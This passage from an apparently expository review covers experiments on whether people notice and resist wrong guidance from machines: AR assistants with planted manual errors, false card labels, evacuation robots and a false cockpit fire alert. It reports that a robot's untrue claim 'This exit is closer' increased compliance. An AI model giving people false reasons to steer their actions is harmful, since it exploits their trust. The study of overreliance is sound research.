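The reversals were also unusually obvious errors. Each student had just chosen the direction of movement, so a reversal contradicted both what they intended and what they expected to feel, a mismatch that a forward model should detect. Someone who has never opened a child-proof bottle has no correct movement in mind to compare with the machine's. The orthosis results therefore apply best to a machine that departs from the user's plan, and are a poor guide to how people respond when the machine supplies a wrong plan.

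Students noticed the wrong movement too late to prevent it. By the time a typical student squeezed the ball, the brace had been moving in the right direction again for almost half a second. Part of the delay was the time it takes to squeeze, and a person resisting with the same arm might react sooner. Still, a machine that acts in a quarter of a second can finish a wrong movement before the user can object.

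### Steering wheels that pull the wrong way

Unlike the orthosis study, driving experiments give people a visible goal and a chance to overpower the machine. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, had 11 people steer a simulated vehicle around obstacles on the centre line of a road. An automated system could also turn the wheel through a motor. In each run of ten obstacles, the researchers hid two from the driver and two others from the automation. If the automation was steering and failed to detect an obstacle, it kept following the centre line straight towards it. Obstacles came into view about four seconds ahead.

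The researchers compared three ways of dividing control. In haptic shared control, the driver and the motor both acted on the wheel all the time, and the driver could override the motor by steering more firmly. In the autopilot condition, the motor steered until the driver pressed a button. In the active safety condition, the driver steered until the automation predicted a collision, and the motor then took over with more force. The number of collisions depended on who could detect the obstacle:

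| Way of dividing control | Hits when only the driver could see the obstacle | Hits when only the automation could detect it | Hits when both could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haptic shared control | 2 of 66 (3%) | 3 of 66 (5%) | 1 of 198 (0.5%) |
| Autopilot | 1 of 66 (1.5%) | 4 of 66 (6%) | 5 of 198 (2.5%) |
| Active safety | 0 of 66 | 19 of 66 (29%) | 3 of 198 (1.5%) |

Drivers almost always corrected the automation when they could see the obstacle it had missed. They steered around the obstacle in 64 of 66 cases under haptic shared control and in 65 of 66 under autopilot. Under active safety, drivers had no wrong pull to resist in these cases, because the motor stayed idle unless the system detected something.

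However, drivers corrected later when the automation had missed an obstacle. Under haptic shared control, vehicles that avoided the obstacle were a metre off the centre line 12.1 metres before reaching it if both driver and automation could detect it, but only 9.7 metres before if the automation had missed it. Under autopilot, the distance fell from 11.6 to 8.3 metres. At the vehicle's constant speed of 10 metres per second, these differences amount to delays of about a quarter and a third of a second. Drivers who had to press a button also swung wider around the obstacle, perhaps because they had started later. Four seconds' notice left enough room for this, but a shorter warning might not have.

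Errors were especially easy for these drivers to spot because Bhardwaj and colleagues had told them exactly how many obstacles the automation would miss, and each one was in plain view on the road. The low collision rates show that people can override a wrong pull when they expect it and can see why it is wrong, but not what they would do after months of faultless automatic steering.

Obstacles that only the automation could detect posed the opposite problem, because the driver had to let the wheel turn for no visible reason. People hit few of these obstacles under haptic shared control and autopilot. They hit 29% under active safety, although the researchers had given the motor enough force to take control. A hit doesn't prove that the driver fought the wheel, but a sudden, strong turn towards the edge of an apparently empty road would give most people a reason to resist. If drivers did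 resist, they mistook correct steering for an error, and the consequences were worse than when they failed to catch real errors.

Other research makes that explanation plausible. *Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance* reports that in earlier European studies drivers tended to hold the wheel and disturb the automatic steering. In *Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention*, Fricke, Schieben and colleagues (2015) had 40 people in a simulator face a collision that they could not prevent. Most held on to the wheel while the automation steered. The researchers asked them to hold it loosely on a second drive and included a false alarm in a third. A loose grip interferes less with a correct intervention, but it also resists a wrong one less.

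Engineers can instead briefly disconnect the steering wheel from the road wheels, so that a tight grip no longer interferes. *Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance* describes a research vehicle that does this, in which the driver rejects a false swerve by turning the wheel against it by more than a set amount. The researchers tested the vehicle on a track with 45 people, in one scenario that justified the swerve and another that did not. If the set amount is high, drivers will spoil fewer correct swerves but find it harder to cancel false ones. A person's own threshold for rejecting an instruction involves the same trade-off.

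Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, studied automated steering that failed without warning. How quickly drivers responded, how much their response times varied, and how they corrected the vehicle's path all depended on how severe the failure was and how much else they had to think about. The students in the orthosis experiment had nothing else to think about, and their brace went fully into reverse, so their 98% is probably close to the best people can do. The rate could be much lower if a machine slightly misdirected a busy person's arm.

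## Experiments with displayed and spoken instructions for manual tasks

In an experiment that Rejc ran in Graz, Austria, 11 of 18 people followed at least one wrong instruction while their headset displayed a correct manual. They did so even though people can think before acting on spoken or displayed instructions, which should make a wrong instruction easier to stop than a wrong pull on the arm.

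### Three wrong steps beside a correct manual

The participants were 20 to 42 years old. They knew AI systems fairly well, had hardly used augmented reality, and were new to the juice-mixing rig, which imitates an industrial machine. The rig has six vessels on stands, temperature and pH sensors, a panel of pump switches, and a vessel at the back that collects the mixture. Coloured water stands in for juice. After a practice session, everyone did three mixing tasks in the same order. They asked the assistant for guidance by voice, and it replied in a chat window and in synthetic speech, while virtual cubes marked the relevant parts of the rig.

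The assistant's language model drew its answers from a copy of the manual. For the first task, Rejc altered three of the 16 small steps in that copy and left the participants' own copy correct. Whenever the assistant answered, the headset also showed the matching page of the correct manual, with its picture, next to the chat window. The assistant's guidance for the second and third tasks was correct. Participants learned about the errors only at the end of the session.

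| Step | Correct manual | Assistant's altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filling the vessels | Red water goes in the smaller vessel and plain water in the larger one | Red water goes in the smaller vessel, and so does plain water |
| Fitting the sensors | Put the lid on, then push the sensors into their ports | Put the sensors in the vessel, then put the lid on top of them |
| Pumping the plain water | Use the switch for pump 4 | Use the switch for pump 3 |

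Of the 11 people who followed errors, five followed one, two followed two, and four followed all three. With so few participants, the true share of people who would follow at least one could be from about 36% to 83%. The 2026 ACM Conference on Conversational User Interfaces accepted a short paper on the experiment, *An Investigation of Trust and Overreliance on Conversational Instructions in Augmented Reality*.

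The error in filling the vessels should have been the easiest to catch by reading alone, because following it puts both liquids in the smaller vessel and leaves the larger one empty. Eight people followed it, more than followed either of the other errors. But the language model may have reworded the step, so participants may not have encountered the contradiction in that form. It was also the first error, and people may have become more careful afterwards. The share who followed each error fell from 44% for the first to 33% for the last, a difference of only two people.

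### Plausible errors and visible failures

In the muscle-stimulation study by Ho and colleagues, participants succeeded in 90% of the trials that began with an error. This result differs from Rejc's partly because Rejc used stricter scoring, which required people to catch an error before acting on it.

The errors were also harder to see. A user whose pill bottle stays shut knows that something is wrong. On the juice mixer, a vessel fills equally well with the wrong liquid, and a newcomer doesn't know how the finished set-up should look unless they study the pictures in the manual.

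Only the pump error was likely to have an obvious result. Participants were supposed to fill the collecting vessel to a height of two or three centimetres, but the switch for pump 3 would presumably have moved none of the plain water. Six of the 18 participants followed this error, fewer than followed any other, and some of them may have discovered it within seconds of turning the switch.

The manual made up for the participants' lack of experience, because they could see that one text named pump 4 and the other pump 3 without understanding juice mixers. But they had to compare the two texts, and nothing in the task prompted them to do so. The assistant didn't ask questions like those that Zhang, Yan and Suzuki (2025) added to augmented reality instructions to make users challenge their assumptions. Rejc therefore tested whether people will look for an error they have no reason to expect,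 whereas Ho and colleagues mostly tested what people do once an object or a strange movement has made the error obvious.

People at home might do better or worse than those in Graz. Few would have a correct manual open at the right page, but many would be handling objects they have used before and could reject a wrong instruction from memory.

### Trust before and after the errors

Participants rated their trust in the assistant before the first task and after each one. They scored six statements from 1 to 5, including one about whether they could count on the AI to be correct all the time.

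| | Before the tasks | After the first task, with three errors | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed at least one error (11 people) | 3.14 | 2.92 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Followed none (7 people) | 2.98 | 2.17 | 2.19 | 2.17 |

People who trusted the assistant more after the first task had followed more of its errors. The rank correlation was 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In Rejc's regression, each extra point of trust was associated with following about 2.2 times as many errors (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.1). Rejc concludes that people who trust such a system more are more likely to follow it when it is wrong.

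Participants gave these ratings after they had met the errors, so catching the errors may have lowered their trust. The two groups were only 0.16 points apart before the tasks and 0.75 apart after the first task, as we would expect if people started with similar trust and lost it when they caught the assistant's mistakes. Rejc also suggests this explanation, but trust and error-catching may each have affected the other. The answers to the initial questionnaire were not very consistent with one another, which could have hidden a link between early trust and later behaviour. Trust was no longer statistically significant when Rejc added six other predictors to the regression, but a model with seven predictors and 18 people is weak evidence either way.

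A separate questionnaire asked about language models in general, such as whether the participant tended to trust them more than other people. The answers had no significant relationship with the number of errors the participant followed. Developers may therefore learn little about who will follow wrong steps by asking users what they think of AI.

The participants who followed errors lowered their trust ratings least, although they had the most reason to lower them. This fits the idea that errors people miss don't reduce their trust in an assistant, but the difference between the groups' declines was not statistically significant and may be due to chance. Among those who followed no errors, trust stayed low through two further tasks with correct guidance, which had 34 small steps in all.

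Rejc also looked at 18 other participants who had used the same assistant, without deliberate errors, a few months earlier. After the first task, the earlier group's trust averaged 3.51, compared with 2.63 for the group that encountered errors. Rejc attributes this gap of 0.88 points to the errors. But the earlier group had started out 0.40 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant but is almost half of the later gap.

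### Looking at the manual and still following the error

The headset recorded where people looked, and Rejc found that those who followed errors had still looked at the manual. During the first task, they looked at it for an average of 333 seconds, compared with 289 seconds for those who followed none. The number of errors a person followed had almost no correlation with time spent looking at the manual (−0.10) or the chat window (−0.13).

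Total looking time can't show why a participant looked at the manual. One participant might study its picture to see how high to fill a vessel and never compare its text with the assistant's instructions. Another might compare the two and still follow the assistant. The recordings can't distinguish these cases, but they do rule out the simplest explanation, that careful people open the manual and careless people don't.

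With all three tasks combined, people who trusted the assistant more looked at the chat window for longer and at the manual for less time. These correlations were modest (0.29 and −0.33), and they count each participant three times, once per task, which makes them look more certain than they are. Within individual tasks, the only significant correlation was between trust and time spent looking at the chat window in the last task.

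In the first task, the 18 people in the earlier group looked at the manual for 151 seconds on average and at the chat window for 224 seconds. The group that met errors looked at the manual for about twice as long (316 seconds) and at the chat window for one and a half times as long (336 seconds). They also rated the task as more work, at about 8.3 out of 20 against 4.5, although one group answered on paper and the other on a screen. Perhaps the errors made many people sense that something was wrong, so they looked at the manual more even when they did not find the problem. Rejc did not test this difference in looking time, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

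People who followed planted errors also did worse on the rest of the task. They completed 69% of the first task's steps correctly, against 94% for those who followed none. They followed an average of 1.9 errors in 16 steps, which accounts for 12 percentage points, only about half of the gap. They still did worse on the two later tasks, where the guidance was correct, completing 89% of steps correctly against 96% and then 77% against 88%. Some may have been struggling with the rig from the start, and a person who doesn't understand a machine has little basis for judging an instruction. If so, helping people understand the task might prevent more errors than warning them about the assistant.

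### Why people rely on such guidance

An assistant that is wrong in three steps out of 16 may still be the best help available. Bellos, Li and colleagues, in *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, measured how much an augmented reality assistant helps with physical tasks when nobody plants errors in it. Twelve university students made tea, pinwheel sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and applied a tourniquet. Each student did the same task three times, once with the assistant, once with detailed paper instructions, and once with only the task's name and a short description of the goal. The researchers varied the order, so they could look separately at the students' first attempts:

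| Help on a first attempt | Attempts that succeeded | Steps with an error | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 39% | 106 seconds |
| Paper instructions | 29% | 18% | 144 seconds |
| AI assistant | 70% | 16% | 187 seconds |

The success rate with the assistant was more than twice that with the paper instructions. A student who had tried both would have good reason to follow the assistant, and to keep following it after an occasional bad answer.

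However, the error rate per step was nearly the same with the assistant as with paper. These errors were the students' own, such as using the wrong object or stirring instead of folding, so they show how many mistakes people make even with help, not how often the assistant was wrong. If each step of an eight-step task independently had a 16% chance of error, about three-quarters of attempts would include at least one. Since 70% of attempts succeeded, either the mistakes clustered in a few attempts or many of them did no lasting harm. In the second case, people would often finish without learning that they had gone wrong.

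The assistant may have caused some of those mistakes. It tracked the student's progress through a camera and could misjudge which step the student had reached. Bellos and colleagues define a measure of how often its instruction matched the student's actual step, but they do not report the result. The students rated the relevance of its answers 2.67 out of 5, their lowest rating, and their overall satisfaction only 3 out of 5. So people can benefit greatly from an assistant whose answers often seem irrelevant, and they may need to ignore some of its output to use it well.

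The comparison between first attempts rests on few sessions. The 28.57% success rate with paper could be two successes in seven attempts or four in 14. Later attempts are harder to interpret because the students had practised. Students who started with the assistant later succeeded in 67% of unaided attempts, compared with 50% for those who started with paper. If that difference is real, people can learn enough from an assistant to need it less, which should also help them recognise its errors.

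In the earlier group in Graz, people who trusted the assistant more found the tasks less demanding, with rank correlations between −0.58 and −0.65. This relationship was weaker in the group that had only paper-style instructions. Handing over some of the thinking may have made the work easier, or people who found the work easy may have credited the assistant.

### False labels on real cards

An augmented reality headset can also mislead by labelling an object wrongly. *The Impact of Manipulative Content on Human Performance in Augmented Reality* (Anspach, 2025) tested this with the card game Concentration, in which players turn over two cards at a time to find matching pairs. Nineteen people played with 16 real cards, and Anspach analysed the results of 16 players. When a player first turned over a card, a label appeared beside it and stayed for the rest of the round, even after the card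 was face down again.

Everyone played five rounds in random order. In one round the labels named the cards correctly. In another they were false, so the eight of hearts might be labeled "five of hearts". In a third they gave irrelevant facts about platypuses. A fourth round mixed all three types of label, and a fifth had no labels. Players knew that labels might appear but not which type.

| Labels | Average number of pairs turned over to finish |
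|---|---|
| Correct | 13.4 |
| None | 17.3 |
| Mixed | 17.9 |
| Irrelevant | 19.2 |
| False | 19.3 |

Correct labels clearly helped, since players no longer had to remember the cards. Three players compared this to cheating. Anspach concludes that false labels reduced performance. Players with false labels did do worse than players with correct ones, but not significantly worse than players with none. They turned over two more pairs on average than players without labels, and a larger experiment might show whether that difference is real. The clearest harm came from the platypus facts, which lengthened a round from 91 seconds without labels to 134.

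Players could easily catch a false label when it first appeared, because the real card lay face up beside it. The difficulty came later, when the card was face down and only the label remained. Some players said they mixed up the labels with the cards they had memorised. Noticing an error once may therefore not be enough if the wrong information stays on display. Someone who rejects a wrong measurement at the start of a repair could likewise confuse it with the correct one after seeing it float beside the part for half an hour.

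After each round, Anspach asked players about their strategies. The answers show how people handle information that is partly wrong:

- Several ignored the labels. Some did so almost at once, while others took longer to realise that the labels were useless and lost time.
- Several found a use for bad labels. Since a label appeared only after someone had turned the card over, even a false one marked a card that they had already seen.
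- In the mixed round, some picked out the correct labels and relied on those. One player found that remembering which labels were accurate was a strain in itself.
- Some took the labels for hints. A few looked for a link between the platypus facts and the cards, and made mistakes as a result.

The players who used false labels as markers had found a workaround. Those who looked for hints resemble the participants in the muscle-stimulation study who found a purpose in a meaningless elbow movement. Anspach suggests that people may start by believing that a device is trying to help them. He cites work by Cheng and colleagues on manipulated augmented reality, in which participants also described the false content as well meant. Because that belief is usually correct, people find it hard to give up when a device starts to fail.

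The interviews lasted about two minutes each, and Anspach reports what "some" or "several" players said without giving exact numbers. The game differs from following instructions because a label describes a card without telling the player what to do. Players also improved with practice, and random ordering spreads that improvement across the conditions but adds noise to a small sample.

### Assistants that fail while someone cooks

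People in the experiments with the cards and the juice mixer had something to check the assistant against, but cooks in a Swedish laboratory had only the assistant's answers. *A Systematic Cross-Corpus Analysis of Human Reactions to Robot Conversational Failures* (Kontogiorgos, Tran and colleagues, 2021) examines sessions in which 44 people prepared fresh spring rolls without a recipe. Each person cooked once with a robot that had a human-like face and once with an Amazon Echo smart speaker, asking the device what to add next. A hidden operator chose the replies and made the device fail at set moments.

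The device failed in five ways: it answered late, broke off in the middle of an instruction, repeated an earlier step, started again from the beginning, or gave wrong guidance by telling the cook to pick up an ingredient that was not on the table. Nobody could carry out that last instruction, so the cooks could not make the kind of error that Rejc counted. The experiment instead shows what people do once they are stuck.

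The cooks mostly responded to failures by talking. Across all five kinds of failure, they used an average of 7.3 words each time they spoke, compared with 4.4 when the device was working properly. Their language also became more negative. Talking more did little good, because the device responded as if it did not understand questions about a failure and prompted the cook to go on to the next step. A cook who asked about a missing ingredient therefore had to give up on it or choose something else.

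The cooks also hesitated during failures. They looked at the device more, said things like "okay" less often, and moved less, with about 1.2 metres of head movement between instructions instead of 1.4. Someone who stands still and looks at the device has probably noticed a problem even if they say nothing. Kontogiorgos and colleagues measured speech only when a participant spoke, so a cook who waited in silence would not have affected the word count. The word count also cannot distinguish a repeated question from a rephrased one, or show that someone silently reached for a different vegetable.

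People sometimes say less after a machine fails. The same analysis covers 103 conversations in which people and a robot ranked items by importance, for example for survival in a desert. After a failure, participants said 7.5 words on average, compared with 14 otherwise. A likely reason for the difference is that the cooks had to get the next instruction from the device, whereas people in a discussion could carry on with their own opinion.

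The shape of the device also affects how people react. *Behavioural Responses to Robot Conversational Failures* (Kontogiorgos, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) found that people reacted to a human-like robot's failures more through where they looked, and to a smart speaker's failures more through speech. A company that counts spoken complaints might therefore wrongly conclude that its human-like robot fails less often.

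Half of the cooks worked under time pressure because they had been promised a second cinema ticket if they were among the fastest fifth of participants. They finished in 352 seconds on average, against 419 for the rest, but did not ask significantly fewer clarifying questions. Being in a hurry might matter more with errors like those in Graz, where people could follow the wrong step and keep going, than when an ingredient is missing and the cook has to stop.

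## Experiments with robots that give directions or make odd requests

People can know that a machine has been unreliable and still follow its instructions. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire emergency in a real building and had a robot point the way out. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed it, although half had seen it guide them badly a few minutes earlier.

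### A guide robot in a smoky hallway

Georgia Tech's news release *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. Most of the volunteers were college students, and the researchers did not tell them what the study was about. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot, which a hidden researcher controlled, to a conference room. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. On some runs it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The participant then shut the conference room door, completed a survey and read a magazine article while the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.

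When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through, which had exit signs, was in another direction.

The researchers had expected people to ignore a robot that had already failed. Thirteen people is a small sample, but if all 13 follow the robot, the true share of people who would follow it is unlikely to be below about 75%.

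Another 16 volunteers took part in exploratory runs with different failures. Several saw the robot stop on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. In another variation, the robot made its mistake during the emergency by pointing to a dark room with furniture in the way and no visible exit. Most people who saw this did not leave the way they had come in, and some headed for the dark room.

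Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, report that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail "followed or stood by" it, as did all 13 who had not seen it fail. The 29 appear to be the 13 from the main experiment and the 16 from the exploratory runs. If so, 14 of those 16 followed or stood by the robot. Someone who waits beside a robot instead of walking into a dark room may well have noticed the error and not known what to do next, so counting the two responses together makes people look more obedient than they were.

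The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers as saying that only errors during the emergency persuaded participants not to follow. This fits the earlier prediction that people respond to errors they can see at the time. Participants who see a dark, blocked room have evidence against the current instruction, rather than only evidence about the robot from a detour ten minutes earlier.

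### Whether following the robot was a mistake

Wagner (2024), in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, still concludes that people tend to overtrust robots, relying on them when they should not. That is a strong conclusion to draw from the main experiment, because the robot pointed to a real exit and the familiar way out began in a smoke-filled hallway. A person could reasonably think that a robot that had trouble finding a conference room might still know where the back exit was.

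The result therefore shows that people will keep relying on a guide with a poor record. It isn't an overreliance rate, because the instruction all 26 people followed was not clearly wrong, unlike the errors Rejc planted in the headset study. The smoke experiment's closest equivalent to those errors was the dark room, which only a few people encountered.

Wagner and colleagues say that most participants reported recognising the robot's earlier mistake on the way to the conference room. But many had not noticed the exit sign, because they had focused almost entirely on the robot. Several dismissed the danger as part of the experiment. Others said they had seen and smelled the smoke but had not felt in immediate danger. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) write that some participants also mentioned the robot's "Emergency Guide Robot" sign, which lit up during the evacuation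 and made the robot seem more legitimate.

When the researchers asked participants whether they had trusted the robot, 81% said that following it meant they had. Wagner and colleagues suspect that people worked this out afterwards from what they had done. If so, their answers add little information beyond the fact that they followed the robot.

Disbelief in the fire probably explains some of the behaviour. A person who thinks the smoke is fake sees no risk in following the robot. The same research group warns in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) that data from an unconvincing emergency may not be valid. However, participants followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic, so disbelief is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

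Participants may also have trusted the researchers more than the robot. They had agreed to take part in a university study that began with an instruction to follow this machine. The Monitor reports that the researchers wondered whether people were being polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. The breakdown runs are slight evidence against this explanation, since an experimenter had just told those participants that the robot was broken. But when it reappeared with its lights on, they might have assumed that someone had repaired it.

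The remaining possibility is that many people saw no alternative. Under Wagner and colleagues' definition, a decision involves trust only if the person recognises that they have a choice. Someone who missed the exit sign and was looking at a pointing robot may not have made a decision. Wagner and colleagues accept that this situation might fall outside their definition.

A later experiment suggests that people follow such robots by default. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning during a study with a physical robot, which then offered to lead participants to a distant, less familiar exit. The researchers tested 112 people, alone or in groups, under several conditions and report that 95% followed the robot. They also recorded people's impressions of it, but following it was not an error, so the result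 cannot show how often people notice wrong instructions. It does suggest that the participants in the 2016 experiment behaved much as they would have if the robot had never failed.

### Failures in virtual buildings

The same group had expected a different result because people in its computer simulations often stopped using a robot after it failed. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked online workers to find the exit from a virtual maze. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to use a guide robot. In one version, they could earn a bonus of up to a dollar for getting out quickly. In the other, the researchers asked them to act as if in an emergency and told them they would "survive" only if they found the exit in time.

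A good robot went straight to the exit. A bad one either wandered around before finding it or led the participant to the wrong corner and stopped. Among people who had used the robot in the first round, these are the numbers who chose it again:

| | After good guidance | After bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus version | 25 of 30 (83%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Emergency version | 29 of 30 (97%) | 31 of 60 (52%) |

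Participants reacted about the same way to both kinds of failure. In the bonus version, 21 of 30 chose the robot again after it had wandered, and 21 of 30 did so after it had failed to find the exit at all.

Of the 42 people in the bonus version who went back to a bad robot, 20 did not say they trusted it. Twelve of these said they were curious, and two thought the robot did better than they would alone. These people had doubts and used the robot anyway, which makes sense when the worst outcome is a smaller bonus. In the emergency version, people's choices matched their stated trust more closely.

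Few people said they had overlooked the failure. Six of the 42 in the bonus version commented that they had not realised the robot had done badly, and at least two of the 31 in the emergency version did so. But the researchers had deliberately chosen failures that people would notice. They had tried others in a pilot study and dropped them, mainly because participants took so long to recognise them:

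- A robot circled an obstacle, and people needed several laps to realise that it was stuck.
- Another searched everywhere except the place where the exit was. Some people followed it for more than 15 minutes.
- A third kept hitting a wall close to the exit, and people did not understand that it was colliding with anything.

The pilot provides more evidence about detection than the main experiments do. A person following a guide through an unfamiliar building has no correct route to compare with the guide's, and each turn looks as reasonable as the last. The main experiments measure what people do after failures that most of them recognise.

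*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner) used a virtual office that resembled the smoke experiment more closely. The robot led each participant to a meeting room, either directly or by a roundabout route. Participants then read that a fire alarm had gone off, and they had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, and a sign pointed to another about equally far away. Of the 56 people who had been led directly, 71% followed the robot's directions, compared with 24% of the 58 who had taken the roundabout route.

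In the real building, all 13 people who had seen the robot fail in the main experiment followed it. Such a large gap from 24% can't be due to chance, but the two experiments differed in several ways that could explain it:

- The virtual office made the choice explicit. The instructions said that participants could take any path, whereas nobody told the people in the smoky hallway that they had options.
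- Just before the virtual alarm, the researchers asked whether the robot had done a good job. Only 21 of the 58 people who had taken the roundabout route said yes, so most had put their doubts into words moments before choosing.
- People saw the virtual exit sign. Across all conditions, 149 participants did not follow the robot, and 126 of them took the nearby marked exit. Many people in the real building had missed the sign.
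- The virtual robot's fault was slowness, and the participants had a 30-second countdown. In the real building, a detour would have cost little unless the fire was real.
- A robot standing in front of someone may be harder to ignore. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and others in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over video.

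The researchers changed all of these at once, so the experiments cannot show which mattered most. To find out, researchers could repeat the smoke experiment after pointing out the exit signs to half of the participants. If those participants still followed the robot, it would not be because they had overlooked the marked exits.

### Apologies, promises and a false reason

The virtual office experiment also tested whether a short message could regain people's trust after the robot took a roundabout route. A speech bubble above the robot showed either an apology for taking so long or a promise to be a better guide. Some participants saw one of these messages when they reached the meeting room, and others saw one during the emergency. Another group saw "This exit is closer" during the emergency.

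An apology or promise on arrival did not significantly increase the share of people who later followed the robot. When given during the emergency, all three messages increased that share to about the same level as for the robot that had taken the direct route. An empty speech bubble had no significant effect, so the messages probably did more than draw attention. Robinette, Howard and Wagner suggest that a promise about "next time" is weak because there may never be a next time, while a promise about "this time" applies to the choice people are making.

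The evidence that timing matters is stronger for promises than for apologies. A promise during the emergency worked significantly better than one on arrival (p = 0.003), but the same comparison for apologies was not significant (p = 0.089). The researchers excluded the 29% of participants who failed a memory check on the robot's message. People in the groups without a message had nothing to remember, so those left in the message groups may have been paying more attention to the robot, and that could have made them more likely to follow it.

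The robot's claim that "This exit is closer" was also untrue, since the two exits were about the same distance away. Participants accepted it without checking, even though the robot had just led them the long way round. With 30 seconds to get out, measuring the two routes would have taken more time than it could save. In a simulation, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues likewise found that explanations made people more likely to follow a robot when a crowd was going another way (*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, 2020). People's doubts about a guide may therefore have little effect on what they do if its next instruction comes with a plausible reason.

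### Strange requests at home

Unlike an evacuation robot, which tells people something they want to know, the home companion robot in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) asked people to do things that made little sense. Participants first saw the robot either work correctly or behave faultily, and then it made its requests. Booth and colleagues, who summarise the experiment, mention requests to throw away private letters and pour orange juice into a flower pot.

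Participants rated the faulty robot as less reliable and trustworthy, so they had noticed something was wrong with it. Yet its faults seemed to have little effect on whether they did what it asked.

The type of request did affect compliance. People were less willing to do things they could not undo, such as pouring orange juice into soil, than things they could, such as putting letters in a bin. This fits the earlier reasoning about when a check is worth the effort. Participants appear to have judged each request by its consequences rather than simply obeying, and to have given the robot's record little weight.

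An odd request is not necessarily wrong, though. The owner of the house might have wanted the letters thrown away, and a visitor has no way of knowing. Letters in a bin also give no sign of a mistake, unlike a bottle that stays shut. Participants who complied had therefore not necessarily missed an error. They may have found the request strange but assumed that the robot, or the researcher behind it, had a reason.

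In *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, four students at Carnegie Mellon University (Kannan, Yu and colleagues) tried to replicate the experiment on a small scale. They used a robot called Fetch, which a hidden operator controlled. Participants first asked it to bring them soap, a water bottle and an apple. They then asked where each object belonged, and the robot pointed to a fridge, a sink, a drawer or the trash. It was right every time for one group and wrong every time for another, pointing to the fridge for the soap, for example. For a third group, it got the first two objects wrong and the last one right.

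This is closer to a test of wrong instructions, because people know that soap does not belong in a fridge. Participants complied about equally often whether the robot was correct or faulty, but those with a faultier robot hesitated more. They often looked to the experimenters for confirmation, especially before throwing away a full container of dish soap. They had evidently noticed a problem, and their glances suggest they were relying on the experimenters to stop them if it mattered. A person alone in a kitchen would have nobody to check with, and might refuse more often or just go ahead.

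The replication is too small to settle anything. The paper does not state how many people took part, but the average ratings are all multiples of one third, as they would be with three people in each group. All the participants were students at one university. The operator worked from about 30 feet away and moved the robot slowly, so people in the correct group marked it down for slowness, which may have hidden any effect of the errors on the ratings. Kannan and colleagues also say they could not include an irreversible act. They had a full container of soap thrown in the trash, but it could be taken out again.

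### Suspicion at a dormitory door

Booth and colleagues recorded both what people did and what they suspected. They placed a remote-controlled robot at the locked entrances of two Harvard dormitories and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Signs at the doors discouraged residents from letting strangers follow them inside, and less than a week earlier students had received an email warning about thieves who got in that way. After each encounter, the researchers tried to interview the people involved, sometimes running after those who had avoided the door.

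| What the robot asked | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave the building | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To enter the building | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| To enter, carrying cookies for an invented delivery company | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 |

Most people who were alone refused the plain robot, so the smoke experiment should not be taken to show that people generally do what robots tell them. These people had not signed up for a study, no alarm was sounding, and they could easily walk past. Adding a box of cookies and a company name made them four times as likely to help. The robot's request and the security risk were the same, so the difference came from how legitimate the robot looked, just as the lit-up sign had reassured some people in the smoky building.

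In 15 of the 72 encounters, a person or group mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those (87%) they let it through anyway. These look like the clearest cases of people recognising a danger and complying regardless, but they may not be. People helped the robot in only 58% of encounters overall (42 of 72), and it would be strange if suspecting a bomb made them more willing to open the door.

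The interviews may explain this. The researchers asked people who had helped the robot what concerns or hesitations they had, and asked those who had refused why they had not let it through. The first question encourages people to think of dangers, while people could answer the second by just saying they were in a hurry. The researchers also counted suspicions voiced at the door together with those raised in the interview, so some of the 13 may not have thought of a bomb until after the robot was inside.

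## Experiments with trained operators and with on-screen advice

In a flight simulator, nearly all of a group of airline pilots shut down a healthy engine when a computer falsely reported a fire. Pilots rehearse emergencies and learn to compare one instrument with another, so we might expect them to do better than the people in the robot experiments, most of whom had no training for the situation they faced.

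### A false fire warning in the cockpit

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who were used to flying with computerised displays. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes the set-up. The pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While preparing the pilots, the researchers reminded them that they had five other indicators of an engine fire besides the crew-alerting system's message. When that system falsely reported a fire, virtually all of them shut down an engine.

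On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They apparently knew the right rule but didn't apply it, though being asked about fire indicators in a calm setting may have prompted an answer they would not have thought of in the cockpit.

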